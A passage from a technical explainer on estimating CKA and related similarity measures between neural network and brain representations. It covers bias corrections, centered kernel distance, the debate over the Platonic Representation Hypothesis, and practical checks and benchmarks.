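The cause is easiest to see in the feature form of HSIC, which sums the squared covariances between pairs of features. In the numerator of CKA, each pair has one feature from X and one from Y. In the denominator, both features come from the same representation, so the sum includes each feature's covariance with itself. These self-pairs are a negligible share of all pairs in a very large population of features, but in a small sample of features they make the denominator too large and the score too low.

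Suppose that every feature has variance 1 and that someone records p features from a population with participation ratio γ.

1. By the definition of the participation ratio, the squared covariance of two different features averages 1/γ.
2. The squared covariance of a feature with itself is 1.
3. The sample has p(p − 1) pairs of different features and p self-pairs, so the average over all p² pairs is $\frac1\gamma\left(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{p}\right)$ instead of 1/γ.

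The same happens on the other side with q recorded features, which gives Chun and colleagues' formula:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q}\right)}}.$$

If two populations have identical geometry and a participation ratio of 300, and 200 features are recorded from each, the true CKA is 1 but the debiased score is about 1/(1 + 299/200), or 0.40. Reaching 0.95 would take about 5,700 features from each population. With a participation ratio of 20, 200 features would already give 0.91. The shrinkage factor does not depend on how similar the populations are, so it lowers every score for a given pair of regions and sample sizes in the same proportion. Comparisons between regions are distorted more, because a region with a higher effective dimension or fewer electrodes will seem less similar to everything.

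Too few examples raise plug-in CKA and too few features lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel. With 200 examples and 200 features, Chun and colleagues' formula for the plug-in estimate gives about 0.62 in this case. This is closer to the true value than the debiased score is, but only by chance, and the estimate would fall towards 0.40 with more examples.

Murphy and colleagues tested debiased CKA on random matrices, and it stayed near zero. Chun and colleagues point out that the test could not have revealed this bias, because the bias multiplies the true score, which was zero here.

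### Correcting for features as well as examples

The remedy follows the same principle as Song and colleagues' estimator. For a representation's HSIC with itself, Chun and colleagues leave out the pairs in which a feature meets itself. If $x_\alpha$ is the column of X that holds feature α, their estimate can be written as

$$\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\mathrm{HSIC}_u\!\left(x_\alpha x_\alpha^\top,\;x_\beta x_\beta^\top\right).$$

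The numerator normally needs only Song and colleagues' correction, because it pairs features from different populations. If both representations come from the same neurons, for example on two presentations of the same images, the self-pairs must be removed from the numerator too.

The corrected score is no longer a cosine, so in a small sample it can exceed 1, and an estimate in the denominator can be negative, which leaves the score undefined. The ratio also keeps the bias described earlier, though Chun and colleagues found this bias much smaller than the one from sampled neurons. Averaging HSIC estimates over repeated measurements reduces it further. For instance, thirty presentations of the same images give 435 pairs to average.

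The team first tested the estimator on synthetic neurons that each computed a random weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. The weights for both populations came from the same distribution, so the true CKA was 1. They varied the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the dimension one at a time, with the others fixed at 200 or 300. Plug-in and debiased CKA depended strongly on the number of neurons, consistent with the formulas, while the corrected score stayed near 1 even with few neurons.

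The next tests used recordings from two monkeys that had looked at photographs from the THINGS collection. One animal had 1,046 electrodes and the other had 960, spread over the visual regions V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). One test compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same region. Both sets sample the same population, so the true score should be 1 on average. Plug-in and debiased CKA were far too low and rose with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with very few electrodes. This is the most convincing test on real data because the right answer is known.

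The corrected score between the two monkeys was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. In comparisons with the convolutional networks ResNet18 and CORnet-S, all three estimators agreed that V1 matches early layers best and IT matches late layers best. The networks matched IT less closely than V1, but the two monkeys' IT regions also matched each other less closely than their V1 regions did, by a similar factor. Relative to the agreement between animals, the networks were about equally close to all three regions. The uncorrected scores could not have shown this reliably, because for V4 and IT they were still rising when the team used every available electrode.

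The correction can also reverse a conclusion. Chun and colleagues compared how one region represents two categories of object, treating neurons as the rows and images as the columns. A low score then means the region represents the two categories differently. In V1, debiased CKA was low for many pairs of categories, which would suggest that V1 already separates object categories. The corrected score was near 1 for all of them, which fits the usual view that V1 responds to simple visual patterns. The corrected scores generally fell from V1 to V4 to IT, and fell faster for natural objects than for artificial ones.

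### When to correct for features

The correction is appropriate when the measured features are a random sample and the researcher wants to know about the population they came from. This applies to recorded neurons and to a random subset of a layer's units kept to save memory.

Leaving out each unit's covariance with itself is not appropriate when the researcher has the activations of every unit in a layer. The layer is then the whole population, and those covariances are a real part of its geometry. Leaving them out would estimate the similarity of two hypothetical, infinitely wide layers from which the real units were drawn. In a comparison between recorded neurons and a complete layer, only the HSIC of the neural recordings with themselves needs the correction.

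Treating the features as a sample rather than as the complete layer can change the population CKA from 0 to 1. Two random matrices, each with 1,024 examples and 1,024 features, have a plug-in CKA of about 0.50. If the features are complete layers, the layers are unrelated and the population value is 0. But if the features are samples from two infinite populations in which all the examples are equally far apart, the populations have identical geometry on those examples, so their CKA is 1. *Centered Kernel Distance* analyzes the second case and finds that the plug-in score stays at one half as the numbers of examples and features grow together. The data are the same in both cases, so telling which value is right requires knowing how the features were obtained.

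Estimating CKA from a sample of features is even harder when the features have very unequal variances. A random sample of 200 of a layer's 4,096 features has only about a one in twenty chance of including a particular outlier dimension. Most samples will leave that dimension out, but it will dominate the score in the few that include it. Debiasing can make the score right on average across samples, but it does little to reduce the error in a single sample.

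### CKA has no unbiased estimator

*Centered Kernel Distance* proves that, when features are sampled, no formula can remove the remaining bias of the ratio. The proof needs only a simple family of cases.

1. Let $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ be two uncorrelated response patterns, each with variance 1. Every feature in the first population follows $\varphi_1$. In the second population, a feature follows $\varphi_1$ with probability p and $\varphi_2$ otherwise.
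2. The HSIC between the populations is p. The first population's HSIC with itself is 1, and the second's is p² + (1 − p)².
3. The true CKA is therefore $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$.
4. Someone who records q features from the second population learns about p only from how many of them follow $\varphi_1$. This number has a binomial distribution, so the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most q.
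5. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator can match it on average over any range of p.

With one recorded feature, for example, the natural estimate is 1 if that feature follows $\varphi_1$ and 0 if it follows $\varphi_2$. At p = 0.5 the estimate averages 0.5, while the true CKA is 0.71. Recording more features brings the average closer but can never make it exact for all p. The same cases show that squared Procrustes distance, which here equals $2-2\sqrt p$, has no unbiased estimator either. The proof relies on sampling features, so it does not by itself cover layers whose features are all recorded and only the examples are sampled.

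### A distance that avoids the division

The centered kernel distance (CKD) gets around this obstacle by not dividing. It measures how far apart two centered kernels are, using the same three HSIC values as CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathcal H(k,k)+\mathcal H(l,l)-2\,\mathcal H(k,l).$$

Sums of unbiased estimates are unbiased, so one can use Chun and colleagues' estimator for the first two values and Song and colleagues' for the third. In the family of cases above, CKD² is 2(1 − p)², which is a polynomial. Only the squared distance can be estimated without bias in this way, because taking a square root would bring the bias back. Harvey and colleagues had studied the distance under another name before the paper.

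Its main new result is a limit on the variance of the estimate. With n examples and with p and q features, let

$$\varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1p+\frac1q.$$

Then the variance is at most

$$C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right),$$

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The dimension of the inputs does not appear in the rate. Estimating how a single neuron responds to every possible image takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with that dimension, but estimating the distance between two populations does not. The bound is also tighter for similar populations, since the first term vanishes as the distance approaches zero.

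The formula for ε can guide how to divide a recording budget between examples and neurons. With 100 examples and 100 features on each side, ε is 0.03. Increasing the examples a hundredfold lowers it only to 0.020, while doubling the examples and the features on each side lowers it to 0.015. The paper therefore recommends keeping the numbers of examples and neurons about equal if they cost about the same. The constant in the bound is too loose for error bars, so the paper recommends computing them with the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data, in this case resampling examples and neurons together. The bootstrap is unreliable when the distance is near zero, and a permutation test is one alternative there.

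Brain recordings have another source of bias, because a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. If this noise is independent between neurons, the CKD estimate remains unbiased even with one presentation per image. If neurons fluctuate together, their shared noise looks like shared responses to the images, and recording more images or more neurons does not remove the error. The error can make two regions seem more or less similar than they are. Two presentations of each image are enough to fix this, because the estimator can then pair one neuron's response on the first presentation with another neuron's response on the second. Since the problem lies in HSIC, it also affects debiased CKA.

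The experiments support the predicted rate. In random one-layer networks, for which the exact distance is known, the variance relative to the distance converged as samples grew, whether the inputs had 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions. The team also trained convolutional networks on ImageNet with different amounts of noise in their layers. The variance followed the same pattern when these networks were shown ImageNet photographs and when they were shown pictures of objects against white backgrounds, which they had not seen in training. It also followed this pattern for V1, V4 and IT in the monkey recordings that Chun and colleagues used. The variance of CKA estimates followed no single pattern across these settings.

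A final experiment ranked the distances among ten systems: three brain regions in each of two monkeys, and four networks. Small samples reproduced the reference ranking better for CKD than for CKA, especially when there was little data. The paper attributes this to CKA having to estimate the overall size of each representation and divide by it. But CKD may have had an easier task, since it places systems whose activations differ greatly in size far apart, whatever their geometry. The result therefore does not show that CKD ranks geometric similarity better.

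CKD is sensitive to the size of the activations because it is not normalised. Doubling every activation in a representation multiplies its Gram matrix by four. CKA between the original and the doubled copy is still 1, but CKD² is nine times the original's HSIC with itself. CKD also has no fixed upper limit, so a value is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. The paper lists the lack of normalisation as a limitation and does not claim that CKD is a better measure than CKA.

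CKD also squares variances, as CKA does, because it uses the same HSIC values. If we ignore the division by the number of features, an unshared feature with a standard deviation of 50 adds 6.25 million to CKD², while 4,095 unshared features with a standard deviation of 1 add a total of 4,095.

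## Do large models still look alike once chance similarity is removed?

Large vision and language models have more similar representations than chance would produce, but researchers disagree about whether this similarity, as measured by CKA, grows with model size. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected CKA scores for chance, most of their increase with model size disappeared, while a similar trend in shared nearest neighbours remained. A later re-analysis found that the correction can remove part of the CKA trend because of how it handles the best-matching layers.

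### The convergence claim

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks are converging on one shared representation, even when they train on different data or tasks, or when one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption both give a partial view of the same scene, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of that scene. Huh and colleagues reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find them. They acknowledged that the hypothesis is limited because a photograph and a caption don't contain exactly the same information.

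Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour similarity, not CKA. It finds each example's k nearest neighbours in both representations, calculates the fraction of the k neighbours that the two lists share, and averages this fraction over all examples. The score depends only on which examples are nearest, not on how close they are. For unrelated representations of n examples, it averages k/(n − 1), regardless of how many features the layers have. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 examples, that is about 0.01.

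Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. To compare vision with language, they gave Wikipedia images to the vision models and the matching captions to language models, and treated each pair as one example. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* collects related findings from vision, language, speech and neuroscience.

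### How width and depth raise the score

Raw CKA also rises with model size in this comparison, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives two reasons it could rise even if the models were not converging.

Larger models usually have wider layers, which can raise the chance score at a fixed number of examples. The study tested this on families of vision transformers whose members differed only in width. The level that shuffled pairs reached had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two models.

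The other is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compute CKA for every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while a 12-layer and an 80-layer model offer 960. If chance scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most about

$$\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}.$$

For CKA, σ is usually very small. With 1,024 examples and 8,192 features of equal variance, it is about 0.00015, so even the highest score among 16,384 unrelated pairs should exceed the average by less than 0.001.

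Differences between layers can matter much more. Suppose that, on a sample of 1,024 examples, a vision layer has a participation ratio of 100, most layers of a language model have a ratio of 20, and one has a ratio of 300. By the exact formula for shuffled rows, the chance score is about 0.04 for most pairs but 0.17 for the pair that includes the high-dimensional layer, so the maximum over layers is 0.17.

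### Calibration with shuffled rows

The study's correction, null calibration, works with any similarity measure that has a known maximum. It has four steps for a single pair of layers.

1. Compute the score s with the examples correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, where K was between 200 and 500 in the study. Shuffling breaks the pairing but leaves the geometry of each representation unchanged.
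3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the original, from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is usually 0.05.
4. Rescale the original score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

With K = 19 and α = 0.05, for example, the critical value τ is the 19th of 20 scores in ascending order. If the correct pairing scores 0.62 and the highest shuffled score is 0.52, then τ is 0.52 and the calibrated score is 0.10/0.48, or 0.21. Suppose a wider model scores 0.75, but its highest shuffled score is 0.70. Its calibrated score is 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, which is lower than the first model's even though its raw score is higher.

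When researchers report the maximum over layers, they have to calibrate the maximum itself. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute the scores for all layer pairs, and take the highest. Repeating this with K shuffles gives K maxima, which replace the shuffled scores in step 3. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not fully remove the inflation, because the result is still the highest of many scores.

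If the representations are unrelated and the examples are interchangeable, the calibrated score is positive at most 5 per cent of the time. Examples that come in groups, such as several frames from one video, are not interchangeable, so the shuffles have to preserve the groups.

### The trend before and after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied this method to 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. It compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families (2022 and 2023) with 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. For each pair, it used the highest similarity across layers. The table shows the correlation between a language model's rank at predicting text and its similarity to the vision models.

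| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA, four vision models only | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes, four vision models only | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The study concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods (which examples are near which) rather than on one global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video models with language models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model capacity, while agreement on neighbours rose with language-model size, but only for the two largest sizes of video model.

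The CKA trend weakened a great deal, but the remaining correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance at the 5 per cent level, on both global and local measures, so the dispute is only about whether larger models are more alike.

On the real models, debiased CKA still rose with capability until calibration removed the trend, which is puzzling. Debiased and calibrated CKA should agree because both remove the effect of self-products, and they did agree closely in the study's tests on synthetic data. With 1,024 examples, shuffled debiased scores average 0 with a standard deviation of only about 0.0014. Even their maximum over many layer pairs should usually be small, so subtracting it should change little.

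### The effect of choosing the best layer

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the lost trend to calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs, in an independent re-analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle*. The highest observed score may come from one pair of layers and the highest shuffled score from another. The table gives an invented example with two layer pairs, in which shuffled scores hardly vary between shuffles.

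| Model and pairing | Layer pair A | Layer pair B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, correct | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Smaller model, shuffled | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Larger model, correct | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Larger model, shuffled | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Layer pair A has the highest correct score in both models, and its calibrated score rises from 0.33 to 0.39. But the calibrated maximum falls from 0.14 to 0.08, because the chance score of layer pair B has grown. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether two models are related, but when the chance scores of some layers grow quickly, it is a poor guide to whether larger models are more similar.

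Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared 17 vision transformers with four families of language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. For each language model family, they calculated the rank correlation between model size and CKA with each vision model, then averaged these correlations.

| Language models | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
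| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the chance score. It shrank, disappeared or reversed in the other families, where raw CKA did not grow faster than the chance score. At fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. Calibration changed the trends in debiased CKA and shared neighbours by at most 0.06, even for the maximum. This conflicts with the earlier study, in which the trend in debiased CKA dropped from 0.65 to −0.01. That study pooled all the language models, while Shi and colleagues looked within families, which may explain some of the difference.

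The evidence for this explanation is inconclusive. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons had three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The team also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88. Their results reopen the question of global convergence but do not show that it happens.

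### How much agreement on neighbours remains

A similarity score can be far above chance and still be low. Shi and colleagues measured the fraction of 10 nearest neighbours that vision and language models shared on sets of photographs of different sizes. With 256 photographs, the median was 0.091, about 2.3 times the chance level. With 16,384, it was only 0.0085, although that was about 14 times the chance level.

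*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) treats this kind of drop as a sign that vision and language models share only coarse structure. It finds that they agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but agree less on the order of examples within a class. It also reports that the link between stronger language models and closer agreement with vision levels off in recent models. (The paper thanks Phillip Isola, one of the proponents of the convergence hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements.)

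Part of the drop comes from how the measure is defined. Ten neighbours are the closest 4 per cent of 256 images but only 0.06 per cent of 16,384, so the measure tests finer distinctions in a larger set. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the score stayed nearly constant.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply differently, arguing in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement is not only local. They compared minimum spanning trees, each of which joins all the examples using the smallest total length of links. After the same calibration, the share of links that two models have in common also rose with capability. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise that link could replace a longer one and shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues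 found that such links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared. The other links agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but their agreement showed no clear trend with model size.

Both sides report that models agree less on distances than on neighbours, though some of the tests are very strict. You and colleagues weighted each shared link by how closely its relative length matched in the two models. At their moderate setting, a 1 per cent mismatch reduced a link's weight to 0.37, and a 10 per cent mismatch reduced it to almost nothing. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, and found raw scores near 1 but no alignment after calibration. At such a bandwidth, as in the earlier cube experiment, almost every example is similar only to itself, so the test has little power to detect agreement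 on distances.

The study suggested that models might preserve the order of distances between examples while stretching them differently. Shi and colleagues tested this by looking for an increasing function that would turn one model's distances into another's. In all 136 pairs, the best such function explained almost nothing beyond what a straight-line fit explained. The models therefore differ in which examples are farther apart, not only in the scale of the distances.

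### What a shuffled baseline cannot correct

Calibration does not remove the influence of outlier dimensions. The earlier pair of representations shares one feature with a standard deviation of 50, while their other 4,095 features are unrelated. With 500 examples, the chance score is about 0.01 and the actual score is over 0.99, so the calibrated score is also about 0.99. The shared feature affects nearest neighbours less, but it still increases their overlap. By a rough calculation with 1,024 examples, the two representations would share about a tenth of their ten nearest neighbours, or ten times the chance level.

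Clipping extreme values can change the direction of a trend. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each example to length 1. When Shi and colleagues scaled the examples without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend in CKA at middle depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in shared neighbours changed from 0.84 to −0.92. All four figures were calculated after subtracting the average shuffled score.

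Calibration by shuffling also leaves in similarity that comes from the inputs. As calculated earlier, two random layers of 512 features score about 0.98 when they receive the same inputs and those inputs have a participation ratio of 10. Shuffling breaks this agreement, so the shuffled scores are much lower and calibration leaves most of the similarity in the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs. By the same formula, that can hold for linear layers only when the inputs have many more effective dimensions than the layers have features.

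*Centered Kernel Distance* argues that an empirical zero point does not account for biased sampling of examples or neurons. Each shuffle reuses the same examples and features, so it gives no information about those the sample left out. In the earlier case of two identical neural populations with 200 recorded neurons each, debiased CKA was 0.40 instead of 1. The shuffled scores average zero, so calibration would leave the score near 0.40. Comparisons between artificial networks usually include every feature of a layer, so only the choice of examples is a concern. The image and caption results for CKA in both re-analyses come from the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs.

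## How can a reported CKA score be checked?

A reported CKA score needs more than one check, because it can pass one and fail another. The checks below start with the paper's description of its method, then cover the activations and finally the network's behaviour.

| Check | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reported details | the estimator, sample size or choice of tokens is missing | readers can't estimate the chance score |
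| 2. Variance spectrum | one component has most of the summed squared variance | the score compares little else |
| 3. Largest features | the score changes greatly without a few features | an outlier dimension dominates |
| 4. Largest examples | the score changes greatly without a few examples | dominant examples decide the score |
| 5. Shuffled baseline | shuffled pairs score almost as high as correct pairs | there are too few examples |
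| 6. Resampling of examples | scores vary widely or form two groups | a few examples matter too much |
| 7. Second measure | it is barely above its own chance level | only high-variance directions agree |
| 8. Functional test | outputs stay the same when the dominant part is held constant | the network hardly uses that part |

### A score with two faults

Suppose that two representations of the same 500 examples have 1,001 features each. They share one feature of variance 100, and their other 1,000 features have variance 1 and are unrelated. The formulas from earlier sections give these expected scores for normally distributed features:

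| Data | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| All features, rows shuffled | 0.18 | 0 |
| Without the shared feature | 0.67 | 0 |
| Without the shared feature, rows shuffled | 0.67 | 0 |

The population value is 100²/(100² + 1,000), or 0.91. The participation ratio is 1,100²/11,000 = 110, which gives a chance score of 110/(110 + 501), or 0.18. Without the shared feature, the participation ratio is 1,000 and the chance score is 0.67.

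Debiasing alone lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.91, which a reader might take as confirmation of the score. But the shared feature dominates the population value, which is also 0.91. Removing only that feature lowers plug-in CKA to 0.67, and a reader might conclude that much of the similarity remains. Doing both gives 0, the correct value for the other 1,000 features.

### What a paper has to report

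Readers can make a useful check with only the numbers of examples and features. If both representations have n examples and p features, the chance score of plug-in CKA is at most roughly p/(p + n + 1), because the participation ratio can't exceed p. Here that limit is 0.67. A plug-in score near the limit needs a shuffled baseline before anyone interprets it.

The score also depends on what counts as an example. The language tests in the *ReSi* benchmark use one vector per text, either from the token that the classifier reads or from an average over all tokens. Using every token as a row would give long texts more influence. For convolutional networks, *ReSi* treats image positions as extra features for some measures and as extra examples for others. With 5,000 images and a layer of 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, treating positions as features gives 25,088 features and a maximum chance score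 of 0.83. Treating them as examples gives 245,000 rows and 512 features, and the formula then gives 0.002. This second score is too low, because positions in the same image are not independent examples.

A paper should also state the layer and the point within it where the activations were taken, any clipping, scaling or feature standardisation, the kernel and its bandwidth, and whether the estimate is plug-in or debiased. The name "CKA" does not specify these choices. Cloos, Yang and Cueva warn in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* that differences in naming and implementation make comparisons difficult. In a related paper, Cloos and colleagues counted about 100 similarity measures in 14 software packages.

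Testing a CKA function on three small inputs can show what it computes by default, whatever its name. The first is the three-example case from the start, and the second is the four-example case used to explain negative scores, with X = (1, 1, −1, −1) and Y = (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Input | Linear plug-in | Linear debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Three-example case | 0.6 | undefined |
| Four-example case | 0 | −0.5 |
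| Two random matrices, 500 × 1,000 | about 0.67 | about 0 |

In the three-example case, a score of 0.96 means the function does not center the features, and 0.74 suggests it uses an RBF kernel with the median distance as its bandwidth. The random matrices are useful because some functions might replace negative scores with zero, which would make the two estimators look the same in the four-example case.

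### The spectrum, the features and the examples

A plot of variance by component should show squared variances, because CKA squares the variances. In the calculated case, the first component has only 9 per cent of the total variance, which can look harmless, but it has 91 per cent of the sum of squared variances in the population. In a sample of 500, its share of that sum is about 78 per cent, because chance correlations enlarge the other components.

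The next step is to correlate the first principal components of X and Y. Here the correlation is above 0.99. Decomposing CKA into principal components shows that this pair contributes about 0.78 of the plug-in score of 0.93, and chance correlations in the other pairs account for nearly all of the remaining 0.15. If the first components had been uncorrelated, their large variances would have lowered the score.

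One can test whether the component is a single feature by removing the feature with the highest variance and recomputing debiased CKA. Removing a random feature instead provides a control. In the calculated case, removing the highest-variance feature lowers the score from 0.91 to 0, while removing a random one almost never matters. This check can miss a direction that is spread over many features. If a rotation spread the shared direction evenly over all 1,001 features, each would have a variance of about 1.1 and none would stand out, but the spectrum would not change.

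The next check is to rank the examples by their length after centering and look at the longest. In the calculated case, the longest is only about a third longer than a typical example. Leaving out the 10% of examples with the most extreme values of the shared feature lowers debiased CKA only to about 0.80, so the score doesn't depend on a few examples.

The same variance of 100 could come from a single example with a value of about 224 in a feature that is zero elsewhere, which would make that example about seven times as long as the others. Plug-in CKA would again be 0.93, but debiased CKA would be about 0. If the variance came from five examples instead, each would have a value of about 100 and be only 3.3 times as long as the others, but debiased CKA would be about 0.89. Removing those five examples, 1 per cent of the sample, would reduce debiased CKA to about 0.

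### Shuffling the rows

In the calculated case, shuffling the rows lowers plug-in CKA from 0.93 to 0.18, and null calibration gives a score of about 0.91. The check detects a real relationship but does not show that a single feature is responsible.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* computes a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, adding 1, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus 1. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, and the calculated case would have that p-value. A small p-value means only that the score is higher than expected by chance.

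The shuffled baseline has to be recomputed after every removal. Removing the shared feature raises the baseline from 0.18 to 0.67, which is also the new plug-in score. Comparing that score with the old baseline would make unrelated features look strongly aligned.

### Resampling the examples

Resampling estimates how much a score would vary across samples of the same kind. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws n examples with replacement. *Centered Kernel Distance* recommends the bootstrap for estimating the variance of its unnormalised distance, but the repeated examples cause a problem for CKA.

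When an example appears twice in a bootstrap sample, the inner product of the two copies is a self-product, but it lies off the diagonal of the Gram matrix, so the debiased estimator keeps it. A bootstrap sample of 500 contains 499 such entries on average, almost as many as the diagonal has. The average debiased HSIC over bootstrap samples therefore equals the plug-in HSIC, apart from a factor that cancels in CKA. For the 1,000 unrelated features, debiased CKA is about 0, but its bootstrap scores cluster around 0.67, so an interval taken directly from them would exclude the correct value.

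Drawing random halves of the examples without replacement avoids the duplicates. For scores well away from 0 and 1, the standard deviation across halves is also a reasonable estimate of the standard error of the full-sample score. Scores from half the examples are noisier, but drawing each half from the same full sample reduces the spread between them, and the two effects roughly cancel. This approximation fails near zero, where shuffled scores are a better guide. When the rows are token positions or video frames, each half should be made up of whole texts or videos.

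In the calculated case, debiased CKA stays around 0.91 in the half-samples, with a standard error of about 0.01, so the score is precise even though the shared feature still dominates it.

If plug-in CKA is clearly higher in the halves than in the full sample, self-products are inflating it. For the unrelated features, it rises from 0.67 in the full sample to 0.80 in the halves. If the debiased scores form two groups, a few examples may be causing the split. In the version with five large examples, nearly one in five half-samples contains at most one of them and has a debiased CKA of about 0, while the others score much higher.

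### What benchmarks found about CKA

A second measure is most informative if it responds to something that CKA misses, and benchmarks give some guidance on which to choose. *ReSi* compares 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Its six tests ask how well a measure reflects known differences between models or layers:

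- **Accuracy:** do less similar models differ more in accuracy?
- **Outputs:** do less similar models differ more in their predictions for individual examples?
- **Random labels:** can the measure separate models trained with different shares of random labels?
- **Shortcuts:** can it separate models that relied to different degrees on artificial clues to the label?
- **Augmentation:** can it separate models trained with different amounts of altered data?
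- **Layers:** does similarity fall with the distance between layers?

For each setting, the first two tests use ten models that differ only in random seed. No measure did well everywhere, and linear CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

The table compares CKA with Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of nearest neighbours that two representations share, divided by the number that appear in either representation's list of neighbours. The language model is BERT on film reviews, and the vision model is ResNet18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. The accuracy, output and layer rows give rank correlations, and the other rows measure how well the groups separate. A value of 1 is perfect in every row.

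| Test | BERT: CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | ResNet18: CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
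| Layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In *ReSi*, CKA was good at ordering layers and at separating groups of vision models. On BERT it had no useful relation to differences in accuracy, and it was worse than Jaccard similarity at identifying which models relied on shortcuts. Jaccard similarity was the best measure for vision overall, but CKA matched or beat it in five of the six ResNet18 tests, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of how the measures compare on any one model. *ReSi* uses only the last hidden layer except in the layer test, and it does not compare text with images.

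In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) reran the accuracy and output tests with new versions of CKA. For plug-in CKA, the correlation with differences in accuracy ranged from −0.20 for the vision network VGG19 to 0.48 for the language model SmolLM2. Each correlation came from the 45 possible pairs of ten models, so the smaller differences between measures may be noise.

Khandait and Gerken's alternating-diffusion CKA combines several layers of a network. It turns each layer's centered Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for moving from one example to another, multiplies the tables, and computes CKA on the products. In the accuracy test, this raised the correlation from −0.06 to 0.43 on BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SmolLM2, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.17 on ResNet18. On one of Ding and colleagues' hard tests of unusual sentences, it reached a rank correlation of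 0.41, compared with 0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.24 for Procrustes. Khandait and Gerken used layers from across the language models for the accuracy test but only the deepest layers for the output test, so part of the gain may come from choosing suitable layers.

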